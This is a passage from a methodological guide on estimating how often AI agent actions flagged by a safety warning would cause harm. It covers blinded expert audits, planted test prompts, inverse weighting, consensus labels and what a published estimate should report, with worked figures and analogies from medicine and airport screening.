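The reviewers shouldn't know what the user decided, because they might assume that a user who heeded the warning had a good reason. They can guess the decision if the audit contains only heeded warnings, so the developer should mix in some overrides and remove the decision and everything after it from every case.

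The developer can also use the overrides to check the reviewers, because it knows how those actions turned out. Suppose the reviewers recognise 80% of harmful actions but also call 10% of harmless ones harmful. They would then be expected to label 15 of the 100 heeded actions harmful if only about seven were, and *p* would be about 3.4%. This adjustment assumes that reviewers are as accurate on heeded warnings as on overrides, which may be false if the heeded cases are harder to judge.

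Doctors have made similar judgements about patients who fell into a coma after a cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had outcomes that were unknowable for this reason. For each of these patients, three to five experts read a case summary and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from no chance to more likely than not.

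Reviewers of agent actions could give probabilities too. If their average over the 100 audited cases is 15%, the estimate of *p* is again 5%, and reviewers don't have to give a yes or no answer about a branch that a colleague might have needed. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as imperfect evidence and evaluate models separately on patients with known outcomes. A developer should likewise report observed and predicted harm separately, since 60 of the 100 harmful actions here are predicted by experts, not observed.

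#### When reviewers disagree

Agreement between reviewers can be misleading when most actions are harmless. Suppose two reviewers each call 10 of 100 actions harmful and give the same verdict on 90. They agree on only five harmful actions, and they would give the same verdict on about 82 actions by chance if each labelled a random tenth harmful. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, here (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

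Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Agreement among the three was 0.52, measured by a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47). The majority verdict matched Turan's own labels for 74% of the actions. Human experts might agree more on ordinary warnings, because Turan deliberately included many hard cases and gave the simulated reviewers different attitudes to risk.

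The effect on *p* depends less on kappa than on how strict each reviewer is. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, so they considered 30% and 64% of the actions risky. If two human reviewers differed by a similar factor and found 10 and 21 harmful actions among the 100 audited, *p* would be 4.0% using the first count and 6.2% using the second. The developer should report both figures, because the average would hide a disagreement about what counts as harm.

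#### When the worst cases are rare

A random audit can easily miss a rare disaster. If just one of the 400 heeded actions would have wiped a production database, there is a 75% chance it won't be among the 100 that experts review. Missing it hardly affects *p*, which counts every harm equally, but it could lead the developer to remove a warning that had prevented the most expensive accident of the year.

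Choosing cases by how much they matter to the estimate works better than choosing them at random. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) studied how to estimate a prediction model's largest errors when some outcomes are hidden. In experiments with loans whose repayment was known, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then revealed about 16% of them. Revealing the ones that mattered most to the estimate removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty due to the hidden outcomes, compared with 16% when the same number were revealed at random.

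A developer could review every heeded warning that involves a production system and a random sample of the rest. Each randomly sampled case has to count for more in the total. Otherwise the production cases, which are probably more dangerous than average, would push the estimate of *p* too high.

### Testing users with commands that never run

Another way to find the missing harmful actions is to measure *r*₁, the chance that a user overrides a warning about an action that would do harm. Now and then, the product shows a warning about a dangerous command that will not run whatever the user answers. If users approve 40% of these tests, *r*₁ is 0.4. The 40 harmful overrides would then be 40% of all the harmful actions, so there must have been 100. In general:

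*p* = (harmful overrides ÷ all warnings) ÷ *r*₁

For these records, that is (40 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 0.4, or 5%. The test prompts themselves should not count among the 2,000 warnings.

Software testers use the same reasoning when they plant known bugs in a program. If colleagues find half of the planted bugs, they have probably found about half of the real ones. This works only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones.

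Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used test prompts of this kind and found an *r*₁ of 0.86. If the users in the example approved dangerous actions at the same rate, *p* would be 2.3%, slightly less than the raw 2.5%. The correction raises the estimate only if users override fewer than 80% of the warnings about harmful actions, since 80% is their override rate for all warnings.

With only 40 harmful overrides, chance also affects the estimate. If the safeguard gave the same users another 2,000 warnings, the number of harmful overrides would probably be different. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 29 to 54, and *p* varies in proportion.

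| *r*₁ | Implied harmful actions among 2,000 warnings | Estimated *p* | 95% interval from the 40 events alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 10.0% | 7.1% to 13.6% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 5.0% | 3.6% to 6.8% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 2.5% | 1.8% to 3.4% |
| 0.86 | 47 | 2.3% | 1.7% to 3.2% |

These intervals treat *r*₁ as known exactly. If the figure of 0.4 came from 100 test prompts, the interval for *p* would widen to about 3.4–7.4%. The choice of *r*₁ still matters more than the sampling error, since the intervals for 0.2 and 0.8 don't overlap.

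The log also limits *r*₁. Because *p* is at most 22%, *r*₁ must be at least about 0.09 for these 2,000 warnings. If users approved only 5% of the test prompts, the tests must have been easier to recognise than the real dangers.

#### Are the tests as hard as the real thing?

Airports have long used fake threats to test the staff who inspect X-ray images of luggage. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport, with those of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint.

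Screeners who did well on the projected images also tended to do well in the covert tests, but on average screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the covert test items. Results on the projected images were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but overstated how many real threats they would catch.

An agent's test prompts would probably have the same fault if they used obviously destructive commands. Users would reject a larger share of the tests than of the real dangers, so the measured *r*₁ would be too low and the estimate of *p* too high. If users approve 40% of the tests but 60% of the real harmful actions, the method gives a *p* of 5% when the true figure is 3.3%.

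Users can also recognize test items that look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that 34% of the projected images they examined had a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, an object seemed to pass through another item, such as the heel of a shoe. A test prompt that names a server the user's project doesn't have would look just as odd. Developers could instead adapt commands from earlier harmful overrides to the files and branches in each user's project. Those commands also include ones that cause less dramatic harm, which users may be more likely to approve.

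Frequent testing can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People miss more threats when threats are rare, and one purpose of the airport system is to make them more common. Adding 100 test prompts to the 2,000 warnings would roughly double the number of dangerous actions users saw. Users might become more careful, and then the measured *r*₁ would be too low for users who never see a test. They might also start approving suspicious commands because they assume those are tests.

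Results for individual users would be unreliable. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 tests per screener to distinguish good screeners from weaker ones with even modest reliability, and more as the average score rose. Few users of an agent would see that many warnings, let alone that many tests, so developers should measure *r*₁ for large groups.

#### Comparing the tests with the audit

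A developer who uses both methods can check one against the other. The audit implies that 40 of 100 harmful actions were overridden, which matches the test result of 0.4. If the two results differ, at least one of them is wrong, and the true rate may not lie between them.

For example, suppose the 40 recorded cases are only half of the harmful overrides, because people didn't notice the rest. With 80 harmful overrides and 60 harmful heeded actions, the true *p* is 7%, but the audit still gives 5%. Users approved 80 of the 140 harmful actions, so accurate test prompts would put *r*₁ at 0.57 and *p* at 3.5%. Both estimates are too low, so their average is too.

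### Weighting the overrides

The developer can use inverse probability weighting without reviewers or fake prompts. The developer uses the log to estimate the probability that users override each kind of warning, then weights each override by one divided by that probability. If users override one in four warnings of some kind, each override of that kind counts four times.

The 2,000 warnings might break down as follows:

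| Type of action | Warnings | Overridden | Weight of each override | Harmful overrides | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package installations | 1,500 | 1,400 (93%) | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Branch deletions | 500 | 200 (40%) | 2.5 | 40 | 100 |
| Both | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | | 40 | 100 |

This again gives 100 harmful actions and a *p* of 5%. The calculation assumes that, among branch deletions, users were as likely to override the harmful ones as the harmless ones. Suppose that users asked their colleagues before deciding, and that 150 of the 300 deletions they declined would have destroyed someone's work. The true *p* is then 9.5%, but the log and the weighted estimate are unchanged. If the log recorded the colleagues' answers, the developer could use them to split the deletions into two groups and correct the error.

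*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) shows the problem in a simulation based on heart patients whose outcomes are known only if doctors tested them. A model ranked the patients in the wrong order of risk, and weighting by the recorded feature alone made no difference. Weighting that also accounted for the hidden factor restored the right order, but the researchers could do this only because they had created it themselves.

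More elaborate methods have the same limitation. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses a "doubly robust" estimator, which combines weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. This estimator can still work if one of the two parts is wrong, but only if the recorded features account for people's choices. A developer who uses weighting should therefore be able to say what users knew when they decided and where the log records it.

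Weighting is also unstable when overrides are rare. If users override two of 100 warnings about some action, each override has a weight of 50. One harmful override would add 50 harmful actions to the total and raise *p* by 2.5 percentage points. If users heed every warning about wiping a database, there are no overrides to weight, so the method adds no harmful actions for that group, however dangerous those actions are.

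### Using decisions on which people agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues would fill such gaps by treating nearly unanimous decisions as correct. They train a model to predict the experts' decision. When the model predicts less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome, they use the experts' judgement as the label. They then apply inverse weighting to the remaining cases.

A confident prediction doesn't always mean that people agree, because one person may have made most of the decisions of that kind. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore measure how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted for slightly more. They treat a decision as a consensus only if the prediction doesn't depend too heavily on a few people. A developer would need this check if, for example,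 a single cautious engineer handled all the warnings about a payment system.

The method had little effect in its first test on real data from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, probably because workers rarely agreed confidently that a call needed no investigation. The 2021 study used it instead to find children whom workers consistently considered at risk but who were not later removed from home. This improved the model's precision for these cases, because removal from home is an incomplete measure of risk.

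That version lets a consensus replace a known outcome. A developer who wants to estimate *p* shouldn't do this, because it would relabel harmful overrides as safe wherever users almost always approve. The consensus should fill in only missing outcomes.

Even then, the method fails if users share a mistaken belief. Turan's test set includes harmless commands that look alarming, such as one that deletes a folder of downloaded packages that the user can download again. Suppose 100 of the 400 heeded warnings concern this command, and every user declines because the word "delete" worries them. The method would label all 100 actions harmful. If the log also contained 100 truly harmful actions, the estimate of *p* would double from 5% to 10%.

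More data from the same users would only make the consensus look stronger. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that observed data alone can't establish whether a consensus is correct. In this example, an expert could find out by reviewing a few of the 100 cases, so the method works best as a supplement to an audit.

### Other sources of information

Sometimes the overall rate of harm is known from another source. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied breast cancer among younger women in the UK. About half had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed. According to published statistics, the rate for all women in this group is about 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among those who had no mammogram.

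No comparable statistics exist for flagged agent actions, but a developer could produce some by running a new classifier silently for a month before launch and recording what it would have stopped. Because every flagged action still goes ahead, the harm rate among those actions is a direct estimate of *p* for that month, though users may phrase requests differently once the warnings begin.

A developer who can defend a limit on how much overridden and heeded actions differ can also report a narrower range for *p*, as Mansouri does for a prediction model's largest errors. A company that assigns flagged actions to approvers at random can compare lenient approvers with strict ones to see how much harm the additional approvals cause. A safeguard could let through a small random share of the reversible actions it flags. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes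 adding similar randomness to automated decisions at the payment company Stripe, which include blocking suspected fraud.

### What to report

A published estimate of *p* should include enough detail for readers to see which warnings it covers and how much of it depends on assumptions. For the example in this section, a short report could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 2,000 warnings from one version of the classifier over three months. Excludes hard blocks, test prompts, blocks without a verdict and users in bypass mode |
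| Override rate | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%), counting only approved actions that ran |
| Definition of harm | Lost work or an interrupted service, whether or not the user approved the action, checked 30 days after each warning |
| Raw estimate | 40 of 1,600 overrides did harm (2.5%) |
| Estimate corrected by audit | 5%, based on 15 harmful actions in a random sample of 100 heeded warnings. Reviewers did not know the user's decision. Report their kappa and the result for each reviewer |
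| Estimate corrected by test prompts | 5%, based on users approving 40 of 100 tests |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of about 3.7% to 6.8% for the audit and 3.4% to 7.4% for the test prompts. Without assumptions about the heeded warnings, 2% to 22% for these records |
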